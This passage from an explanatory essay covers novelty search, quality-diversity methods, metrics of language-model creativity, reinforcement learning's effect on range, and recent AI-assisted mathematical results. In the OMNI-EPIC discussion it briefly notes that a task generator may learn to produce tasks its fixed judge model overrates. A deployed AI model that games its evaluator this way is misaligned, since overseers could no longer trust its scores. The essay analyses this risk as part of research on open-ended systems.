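5. Breed the next population from the candidates with the highest novelty, and repeat.

The usual measure of novelty for a candidate x is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i), for i from 1 to k

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 3. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. One that stops at 9 metres has a novelty of about 6.7, so it reproduces even if the goal is at 2.5 metres.

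In their 2011 paper "Abandoning Objectives", Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Objective-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the harder maze, this led them into a dead end near the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. Objective-based search solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. In an easier maze, objective-based search and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search was about three times as fast.

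Novelty search does well in a closed maze because robots can stop in only a limited number of places. Once they have tried the easy ones, they can reach somewhere new only by getting further through the maze, and one of the remaining places is the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering further away from the maze, and the method lost most of its advantage.

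Novelty search has also worked beyond mazes. Stanley and colleagues report that it taught simulated two-legged robots to walk, and that they walked significantly better on average than robots selected for how well they walked. There are only so many ways to fall over, so a robot that keeps doing something new eventually has to stay upright.

In Wiggins's terms, novelty search changes T, the method of searching a space, but not R, the rules that define the space. Its programmers still decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure how different two behaviours are. If they record only where a robot stops, a robot that somersaults to a spot will count the same as one that walks there.

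### Keeping the best of each kind

Searching for novelty alone can produce many candidates that nobody wants. Quality-diversity methods, which followed novelty search, look for good candidates of many different kinds. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. The program repeatedly makes a random change to a stored candidate, finds the cell where the result belongs, and stores it if the cell is empty or the candidate already there has a lower score. A tall, heavy robot never competes with a short, light one, so a stepping stone to a better design can survive as long as it is the best of its kind.

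The variety can be useful in itself. Mouret, Clune and two colleagues used the method to give a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 ways to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the map and was usually walking again within two minutes. The researchers didn't have to predict the injury, but the robot could recover only if the map contained a gait that worked with the damaged leg.

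A grid with 20 divisions on each of two features has 400 cells. Once the program has filled them all, it can find better solutions for each cell but cannot add a new kind of solution. A user can add a third feature, but then the user, rather than the program, has transformed the grid.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An endless process needs a standard of novelty that does not run out. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes one that depends on an observer. As Budd and Scarfe report it, an open-ended system produces a sequence of things that is

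- novel, meaning that for an observer who stops learning at any given time, later things become increasingly unpredictable, and
- learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the sequence can predict it better.

The definition resembles Schmidhuber's reward for compression, but it applies to a system's whole output over time. Like Schmidhuber's reward, it excludes television static, which fails the second condition. A program that counts upwards fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns the rule.

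Hughes and colleagues argue that a system has to be open-ended to go beyond what people know, because it will eventually learn all it can from a fixed set of human data. Their conditions for open-endedness don't include value directly, so it depends on the choice of observer. A sequence of increasingly strange chess problems might meet the conditions for an observer who likes chess but bore everyone else.

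Other researchers have used language models to judge what people would find interesting. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model proposes a new task for a simulated robot and writes the code for its environment. Another model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot then trains on the task, and the system stores the result for use in later proposals. A language model can classify tasks that differ only in the width of a bridge as the same idea, whereas a numerical measure might reward each of them.

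Because the system writes its environments in a general programming language, it can create a much wider range of tasks than a grid allows. The model that judges those tasks is a more serious limit. Its weights are fixed, so its standards are also fixed. It learned them largely from what people have already written, and it may reject something as strange as hyperbolic geometry seemed to Saccheri. The generator may also learn to produce tasks that the model overrates.

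The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, applies the idea of stepping stones to programs that rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, including mediocre ones, and lets any of them produce descendants. Its best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a benchmark of software problems, and a version that always built on the latest agent did worse. But this system measures progress with tests that have definite answers, so its success is little evidence of how well the method would work on open-ended tasks.

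### How open-ended methods run dry

These methods aim to keep producing variety, but none has been proven to produce a particular valuable thing. A chemist who needs a drug for one disease might receive a new and interesting molecule every day for the rest of her career without getting one that treats it. Variety helps her most when she can test many molecules cheaply and any of several successes would satisfy her.

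Even continued variety has been hard to achieve. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, including those designed to diverge, fairly quickly exhausted whatever was new in their search space. Artificial-life programs, which simulate worlds of evolving digital creatures, had the same problem. One of these worlds, Geb, passed the highest level of a statistical test for open-endedness that Mark Bedau introduced in 1992. Yet people who watched such worlds saw creatures learn to do little more than chase each other or grow faster.

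Roli and colleagues describe a similar plateau in Avida, in which small programs evolve and compete for resources. Some become parasites or predators, but complexity always levels off. They blame the fixed ontology, since a program can discover a new food only if the programmers have already made it edible. Stanley and colleagues think that researchers have missed some condition for open-endedness, perhaps a simple one. The plateaus fit both explanations. A simulation that kept producing new things for years would refute the first, but one that stops after a week could lack the missing condition or just have too small a world.

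## Measuring the creativity of language models

A success rate can replace a guarantee only if someone can count the successes. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs. For stories and research ideas, researchers have to score novelty and value in other ways, and every score they have devised fails in some way. The scores also lead to different conclusions about whether language models are more creative than people, mostly because each measures a different part of creativity.

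### Unseen word sequences

The easiest way to score a text's novelty is to check how much of its wording appears in existing writing. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a text has high n-gram novelty if few of its n-grams appear in a large collection of existing writing. The Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this approach. For each length L from 5 to 12, it finds the share of the text's words that are not part of any sequence of at least L words that appears in the collection. It then adds up the eight shares, so a copied text scores 0 and a text with no five-word sequence in the collection scores 8.

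Randomly chosen words would score close to 8, so the index can measure only novelty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well n-gram novelty matches what writers consider creative. The researchers took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two language models with public training data, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more from summaries of the originals. Then 26 professional writers judged short expressions from the passages. An expression counted as creative if the writer thought it made sense by itself, fitted the passage and was novel.

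The main study and a small follow-up produced 8,618 judgements. The writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative about 9% of the time, which is slightly better than average, since they marked about 7% of all expressions as novel. N-gram novelty is therefore a real but weak signal of creativity. It also misses good writing made of ordinary phrases. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

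In text from the two OLMo models, the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its passage. Saakyan and colleagues found no such relationship in the human fiction.

### Distance between meanings

Other scores compare meanings instead of words. A program turns each word or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

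The Divergent Association Task (DAT), a test that psychologists designed for people, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is 100 × (1 − the average cosine similarity between the first seven valid nouns). In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the test to 15 language models, and none scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. The test can still work for people because they find it hard to think of random nouns, whereas a computer can draw them without any creativity.

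Nakajima and colleagues therefore proposed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), in which the nouns must also relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fragmentation, diversity, harmony, coalition and six others. The nouns must first be closer to the cue, on average, than random nouns are. If they are, the model's score is the distance between its nouns, as in the older test.

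Smaller, faster models generally got the higher CDAT scores, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. The ranking depends on how much closeness to the cue is worth. All 15 models passed the first step, and after that a model gained nothing by staying closer to the cue. A test that gave more weight to appropriateness could have put the larger models ahead. (The newest models tested date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.)

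Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure the range of a model's ideas instead. They sample ten possible next steps in a solution, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate

H = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. If all ten steps are paraphrases of one idea, H is 0. If two ideas share the probability equally, H is about 0.69. Human annotators compared three models for breadth of ideas, and this score agreed with them better than cosine similarity did. The agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 against 0.49.

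Researchers first used the same formula, semantic entropy, to detect hallucinations, because a model that hasn't learned a fact tends to give a different answer each time. A high score can therefore reflect either many good ideas or guesswork. Tan and colleagues use a separate panel of models to judge whether the final solution works.

A single number also does not show which part of a text is new. A story may have a stock plot and an original setting. *GENIE* (2026) scores such features separately by asking questions about a story, such as where it takes place, and comparing the answers with those for a chosen population of stories. The scores depend on that population. In the main experiment it consisted of 3,404 stories by language models, so a plot could score as novel and still be common in human fiction.

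### People and models as judges

None of these measures covers value, so somebody has to judge it. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent language models. They asked 115 people, who weren't told who had written each story, to rate the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including surprise, value and overall creativity.

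The raters gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. The Creativity Index was almost unrelated to their ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that rated the same stories, gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. For the human stories, its surprise ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with people's.

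These numbers probably understate how well automatic scores can do. Each story received only about two human ratings, so the average rating is noisy, which limits how closely any score can match it. Tutone and colleagues also used a single judge model, which is much weaker than the best current ones. Saakyan and colleagues got better results with GPT-5, which was about four times as good as random guessing at finding the expressions that professional writers thought novel. In a separate set of passages, the number of novel expressions it found helped predict which of two passages experts would prefer. GPT-5 was much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit.

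Long texts cause a different problem when the judge model reads only a short window at a time. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had base models, which are trained only to predict text, write continuously while he inserted a sentence every few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). When he rotated through the same four sentences, the models often copied their own earlier passages, and the judge scored the copies as surprising because the originals were outside its window. The judge also credited the models with the sentences he had inserted.

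Human judges also have limits, because they often disagree about open-ended work. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Automatic ratings correlated less well with the human averages for answers that people disagreed about or considered about equally good. Part of the drop for the equally good answers is expected, because a correlation falls when there is less variation to predict. But a judge that always picks a single winner would also harm variety most in these cases.

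### Comparing models with people

In the structured imagination task, which the psychologist Thomas Ward introduced in 1994, people describe a creature from another planet. Most invent something with eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave the task to ten language models and 100 people. Three judge models checked each description for ten features, such as movement and reproduction, and gave a point for each feature that differed in kind from those of Earth animals, so a creature earned a point for jet propulsion but not for having six legs.

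With the same plain request, the people averaged 1.93 points out of ten. The models' averages ranged from 2.16 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.88 for Ministral 3 14B, a small model from Mistral. When asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, a request the people never received, every model scored at least 8.68. The low scores on the plain request therefore reflect the models' default behavior more than their ability.

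The comparison favours the models in other ways. A feature that the description leaves out counts as Earth-like, so longer descriptions have more chances to earn points, and the human participants were crowd workers with little reason to write at length. The models' training data also includes decades of science fiction, and the score cannot show whether a model invented a creature or reproduced one from that fiction.

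Different tests therefore put people ahead, level and behind:

| Study | What it scores | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saakyan and colleagues | Expressions that are novel and fit the passage | *New Yorker* fiction | People ahead |
| Tutone and colleagues | Readers' ratings of whole stories | Stories posted on Reddit | No clear difference in creativity |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | Features unlike those of Earth animals | Crowd workers | All ten models ahead |

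The human standard falls from the first row to the last, which could by itself produce this pattern. In the small follow-up by Saakyan and colleagues, the odds that writers would judge an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the published authors. Few Reddit users or crowd workers would match those authors either. The scores also leave out different things. AlienBench does not measure quality, so a dull description of a gaseous creature that reproduces by spores scores well.

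### Whether models have the same ideas

All three comparisons score texts one at a time. A model could do well on them and still give a thousand users nearly the same story. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by asking 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

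Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they mapped the answers from all 25 models, they saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much these similarities mean. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues had reported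 for all pairs of answers to the same request. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also relabelled answers from 43 of the original models by what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, with many other comparisons appearing rarely. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers to this request were even less varied than it implied. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing similarity, because it was one of the least varied of twelve topics they tested.

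Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many people in a group of a hundred might use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small online survey, but they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

### Proposed causes

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models resemble each other because their developers use overlapping data, including text written by other models. Another possible cause is the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant, since it rewards answers that most raters like. Peter West and Christopher Potts reported in 2025 that base models did better than their assistant versions at producing random numbers and original poems. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that this training also explains the caution of larger models on CDAT, but the finished products they compared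 differ in many other ways.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. They built small artificial tasks in which creative success is easy to count. In one, a hidden network links parents to children, and the model has to name two siblings followed by their parent, such as "Ben, Cleo, Anna". An output succeeds if it is correct, does not appear in the training data and does not repeat an earlier output.

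The natural method is to pick a parent first and then two of her children, but the text names the parent last. During training the model sees the correct earlier names, so when it has to predict "Anna" it can look up the parent of Ben and Cleo. It gets little practice at choosing Anna before writing "Ben", and has to learn directly which names follow which. If Anna has ten children, there are 90 ordered pairs of siblings to learn but only ten links between parent and child. A model that learns the links can produce all 90 pairs, while one that learns the pairs tends to repeat those it has seen.

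Nagarajan and colleagues found that methods that predict several tokens together produced more varied and original output. One method hides the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model has to work out the whole answer at once. Another uses diffusion, which refines all parts of a text together.

Their other remedy is to randomise the input by putting a meaningless random string in front of each training example and a fresh one in front of each new request. The model can then use the string to choose a parent before it writes the first name. Different strings lead to different answers even if the model always picks the most probable token. This worked about as well as the usual method of adding randomness to the output, and sometimes better.

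The difficulty is one of learning, because a model that writes one token at a time can in principle represent any probability distribution over texts:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A current model that makes notes before answering could also write "parent: Anna" in its notes and then choose the children. That would remove the obstacle in this task, but it is much less clear what the notes should contain for a novel or a research programme.

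### Temperature and prompts

The usual way to add randomness to the output is to raise the temperature, T. Sampling at temperature T changes a token's probability from p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%, while a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 99%.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, but it never changes how words rank by probability. It gives a brilliant word and a senseless one the same boost if the model assigns them the same probability. It also acts on one token at a time, so it may reword an idea many times without changing it.

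Two studies of temperature measured different kinds of variation. Tan and colleagues compared several answers to the same request and found that semantic entropy rose with temperature. Nakajima and colleagues used the older word test, which measures the distance between the words within one list, and found no consistent effect, as scores rose for some models and fell for others. These results are compatible because higher temperature can make ten lists differ from each other without making any one list more varied.

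More randomness did not remove the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found. Their figure of 61% comes from a test at a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety. Ono Filho built a sampler that prefers unlikely words when no word is clearly the most likely. It roughly doubled the share of unseen four-word sequences, but he detected no difference in the ideas.

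Changing the request has a larger effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would say and then give a different answer. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The variety of ideas rose only slightly, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, and this increase could be due to chance.

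Greater variety doesn't necessarily improve the best result either. Ono Filho had models write rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, a task in which a program can score every rule. Interrupting the models with changes of subject produced three to four times as many different working rules, but the best rule was no better.

### Reinforcement learning and range

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, its answers are checked, and the steps that led to correct ones are made more probable. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes models more reliable without letting them solve anything new. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and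 usually solved more.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and cuts the rate on the second to zero.

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a right answer immediately, but someone with a proof checker and a large budget should use the base model, because the trained model will never solve the second problem.

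Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with many attempts per problem. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. On other tasks, the range of problems it could solve barely grew or shrank.

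A run of failures cannot prove that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts still has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Strictly speaking, a language model that samples from all its tokens gives every possible text some probability, so training cannot make any solution possible that wasn't already.

The useful question is how much training changes the probability of success. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the per-step accuracy to 99%, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts. One side could correctly say that training only reweighted what the model could already do, and the other that it made an impractical search feasible.

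Training can raise a language model's average success rate while removing the rare approach that would have solved an open problem. For creative work, that loss matters as much as the gain, but an average score will not show it.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity and innovation in engineering, argued in 2025 that language models have a mathematical limit on creativity. His argument has four premises:

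1. Creativity is effectiveness multiplied by originality, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The effectiveness of the next word is the probability p that the model gives it.
3. The originality of the word is 1 − p.
4. The score for single words carries over to what the model produces as a whole.

The creativity of a word is then p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Cropley equates 0.25 with the boundary between amateur and professional creativity, and concludes that models of this kind cannot reach expert level.

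Multiplying the two qualities is a reasonable way to express the standard definition, since the product is zero if either is missing. The formula for effectiveness is much harder to defend, because probability measures how expected a word is, and an expected word can be wrong or useless. The model may assign a low probability to a proof step that works, and a checker will still accept it. The writers in the study by Saakyan and colleagues were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was improbable, though most of the improbable expressions still failed.

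Defining effectiveness as p and originality as 1 − p builds the conclusion into the definitions, because an increase in one always reduces the other by the same amount, whether a person or a language model is writing. A reader of *Hamlet* could also assign a probability to each next word, and no word in the play could then score above 0.25, the maximum of p(1 − p).

The formula also fails when extended from single words to whole works. A text of 100 words, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 1 in 10^30. The formula would therefore rate the whole text, like any other long text, as almost perfectly original and almost completely ineffective. An average over single words can't measure the quality of a plot or the validity of a proof either, because both depend on how the words fit together.

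Even if the arithmetic were sound, there would be no basis for equating 0.25 with a level of human skill. It is the largest value that x × (1 − x) can take, and Cropley would have to measure amateurs and professionals on the same scale before he could place it between them. The formula also has no term for selection outside the model, although a system can generate thousands of candidates and let an evaluator keep the best, as the programs that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 did. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much of a target a generator can cover, but these do not limit the quality of a single work.

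## What AI discoveries in mathematics and research show

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that mathematicians had believed for decades. By early December, AI had also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled several other famous problems, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results are new to the world and mathematicians value them highly, so they are creative output by the standard definition. They don't show how often such attempts succeed, or whether AI does as well on work that no program can check.

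### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid gives more pairs. Before shrinking, each point away from the edges has twelve others at a distance of 5, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Dividing all the coordinates by 5 brings those twelve points to a distance of 1. Each pair contains two points, so this gives about 6n pairs, minus some losses at the edges. Dividing by √1105 instead gives each point 32 others at a distance of 1, or about 16n pairs.

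By choosing the distance well, Erdős reached

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that this happens for every arrangement, so that no arrangement does much better than a grid. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, is a multiple of n^(4/3), which left a wide gap. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Thomas Bloom recalls that Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

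OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on 20 May. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon obtained an exponent of 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that exponent, a set of 10^1000 points would have 10^14 times as many pairs as points.

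The idea comes from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system, some ordinary primes split into two factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

This number has length 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by a distance of 1. Each additional prime that splits provides more such numbers, because its factors can be combined with those of other primes. The distance √1105 works well because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and all three primes split. But larger primes require larger grids, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

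Erdős had kept the number system fixed and used more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system:

1. Take a sequence of number fields, systems that add solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions, much as the grid adds i. The degree of a field measures how much it adds.
2. Choose fields in which the same few primes split into more and more factors as the degree grows. The number of length-1 numbers then grows exponentially with the degree.
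3. Collect all the numbers in a field that have a limited size and a fixed denominator. How many there are also grows exponentially.
4. Plot each of them as a point in the plane. Adding a length-1 number to one point often gives another point in the collection.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a field of degree f gives n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f partners. The number of pairs is then about n × 2^f, or n^1.1, and the exponent stays at 1.1 however large f becomes. The actual exponent is much closer to 1. In one worked example by Alon and colleagues, it is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

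The construction fails if either of two quantities, the class number and the discriminant, grows too quickly. Only some combinations of prime factors correspond to actual numbers, and the proportion falls as the class number rises. The numbers in the field also become sparser as the discriminant rises. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of fields in which both quantities grow slowly enough.

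### What people contributed

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one go and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

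People also improved the proof. The model had used many primes, but Sawin noticed that a single one, such as 101, was enough, and the resulting version takes only a few pages. The model drew on a great deal of published work, and Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, complains that its paper does not properly cite closely related ideas.

She also believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's solution, but nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Bloom lists what a human discoverer would have needed: a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to try to disprove what Erdős believed, faith that other number fields could help, and enough knowledge of class field theory to complete the argument. Jacob Tsimerman had most of this. He briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree,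 and he thought of letting the degree grow but found the prospect daunting. Sawin explains that nothing suggested this approach, because the natural version of the method gives Erdős's bound again for any fixed field, which makes the choice of field seem not to matter.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first misheard the news and thought that AI had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening revising his view of the world. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or somewhat more because it is surprising. Another hint would be to let the degree of the fields increase. An expert can replace a hint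 of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, about a million for 20 bits, so only proofs that need long hints are too hard to find by this kind of search.

Gowers guesses that this proof needs fairly few bits, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need many more. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

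Daniel Litt, who checked the proof at OpenAI's request, calls it the first result by an autonomous AI that he finds exciting in itself. He compares the problem to a handful of well-known ones that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and suspects there are more. Such problems may remain unsolved because specialists have settled on the wrong belief or don't know the field the solution comes from. Litt also says that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

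Arul Shankar, another number theorist, thinks the model had an original and ingenious idea, and he disagrees with the suggestion that it just got lucky. In the record of its reasoning, the model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, spent most of its effort on counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the important idea.

The short hints don't settle this, because Tsimerman is right that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Yudkowsky describes a creative surprise as a good idea that comes late in the order in which other people search, and this one came so late that nobody had reached it. It combined old ingredients in a new way, which is the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

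### Three later results

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from an even spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the communities behind the proof language Lean and its library Mathlib confirmed the proof the next day.

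A person contributed much more here than in the unit distance case. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he used a chain of transformations in place of the step that does not carry over, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it far outpaced him near the end.

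Alpöge does not yet understand the whole argument. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, which Anthropic has since used Claude to cut to 76,000. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, and this one has not yet fully done so.

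The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Over several decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. Doubling the size of two very large tables therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

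On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a kind of transformation, likewise keeps some smaller part of an infinite-dimensional space within itself. Formally, the space is a separable complex Hilbert space and the part is a nonzero closed subspace. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that Claude built an operator with no such subspace, and that computer proof checkers accepted the argument.

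Only the last of these three results is a counterexample. Gowers had said that AI might have an advantage only in certain styles of problem, but he bet that its progress would continue, and it has.

### Generating and checking

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, shows most clearly how a generator and an evaluator can work together. It suits problems in which a program can score a candidate, such as finding the smallest set with some property. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes the main loop, which goes roughly as follows:

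1. A person writes a program that scores candidate solutions.
2. A language model writes many solutions in the form of computer code.
3. The system runs the code and scores the results.
4. It keeps the best 10%.
5. The language model writes new versions based on those, and the cycle repeats, up to tens of thousands of times.

A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in some.

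Keeping the best candidates makes a search much faster when partial progress raises the score. Suppose a record-breaking solution needs 20 improvements, and each new version has a 1% chance of making the next one. If the system keeps every improvement, it needs about 100 versions for each, or 2,000 in total. If it starts from scratch each time, each version has a 1 in 10^40 chance of making all 20. This advantage depends on the score rising with each improvement, but an attempted proof with one gap left may be no closer to completion than an attempt with five.

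Without partial progress, the system depends on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that even if eight of ten ideas are wrong, the other two can lead to new research. At that rate, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, and 21 give 99%.

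Somebody still has to recognise the success. Let f be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, and assume that it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If only 1% of attempts are right and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, just 17% of the accepted answers are right. That share rises to about half if the checker wrongly accepts 1%, and to 99% if it wrongly accepts 0.01%. A formal proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a weak generator paired with one is slow and expensive but produces reliable results. If a generator of novels succeeds 1% of the time and its judge is wrong 5% of the time, most of the novels the judge accepts are bad.

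The formula for repeated attempts overestimates the chance of success because attempts by one model share its training and therefore its blind spots. Suppose the model solves half of a set of problems 2% of the time and can't solve the other half at all. Its average success rate is 1%. If attempts were independent, 459 of them would solve nearly every problem. Instead they solve only half, and another million attempts would solve hardly any more.

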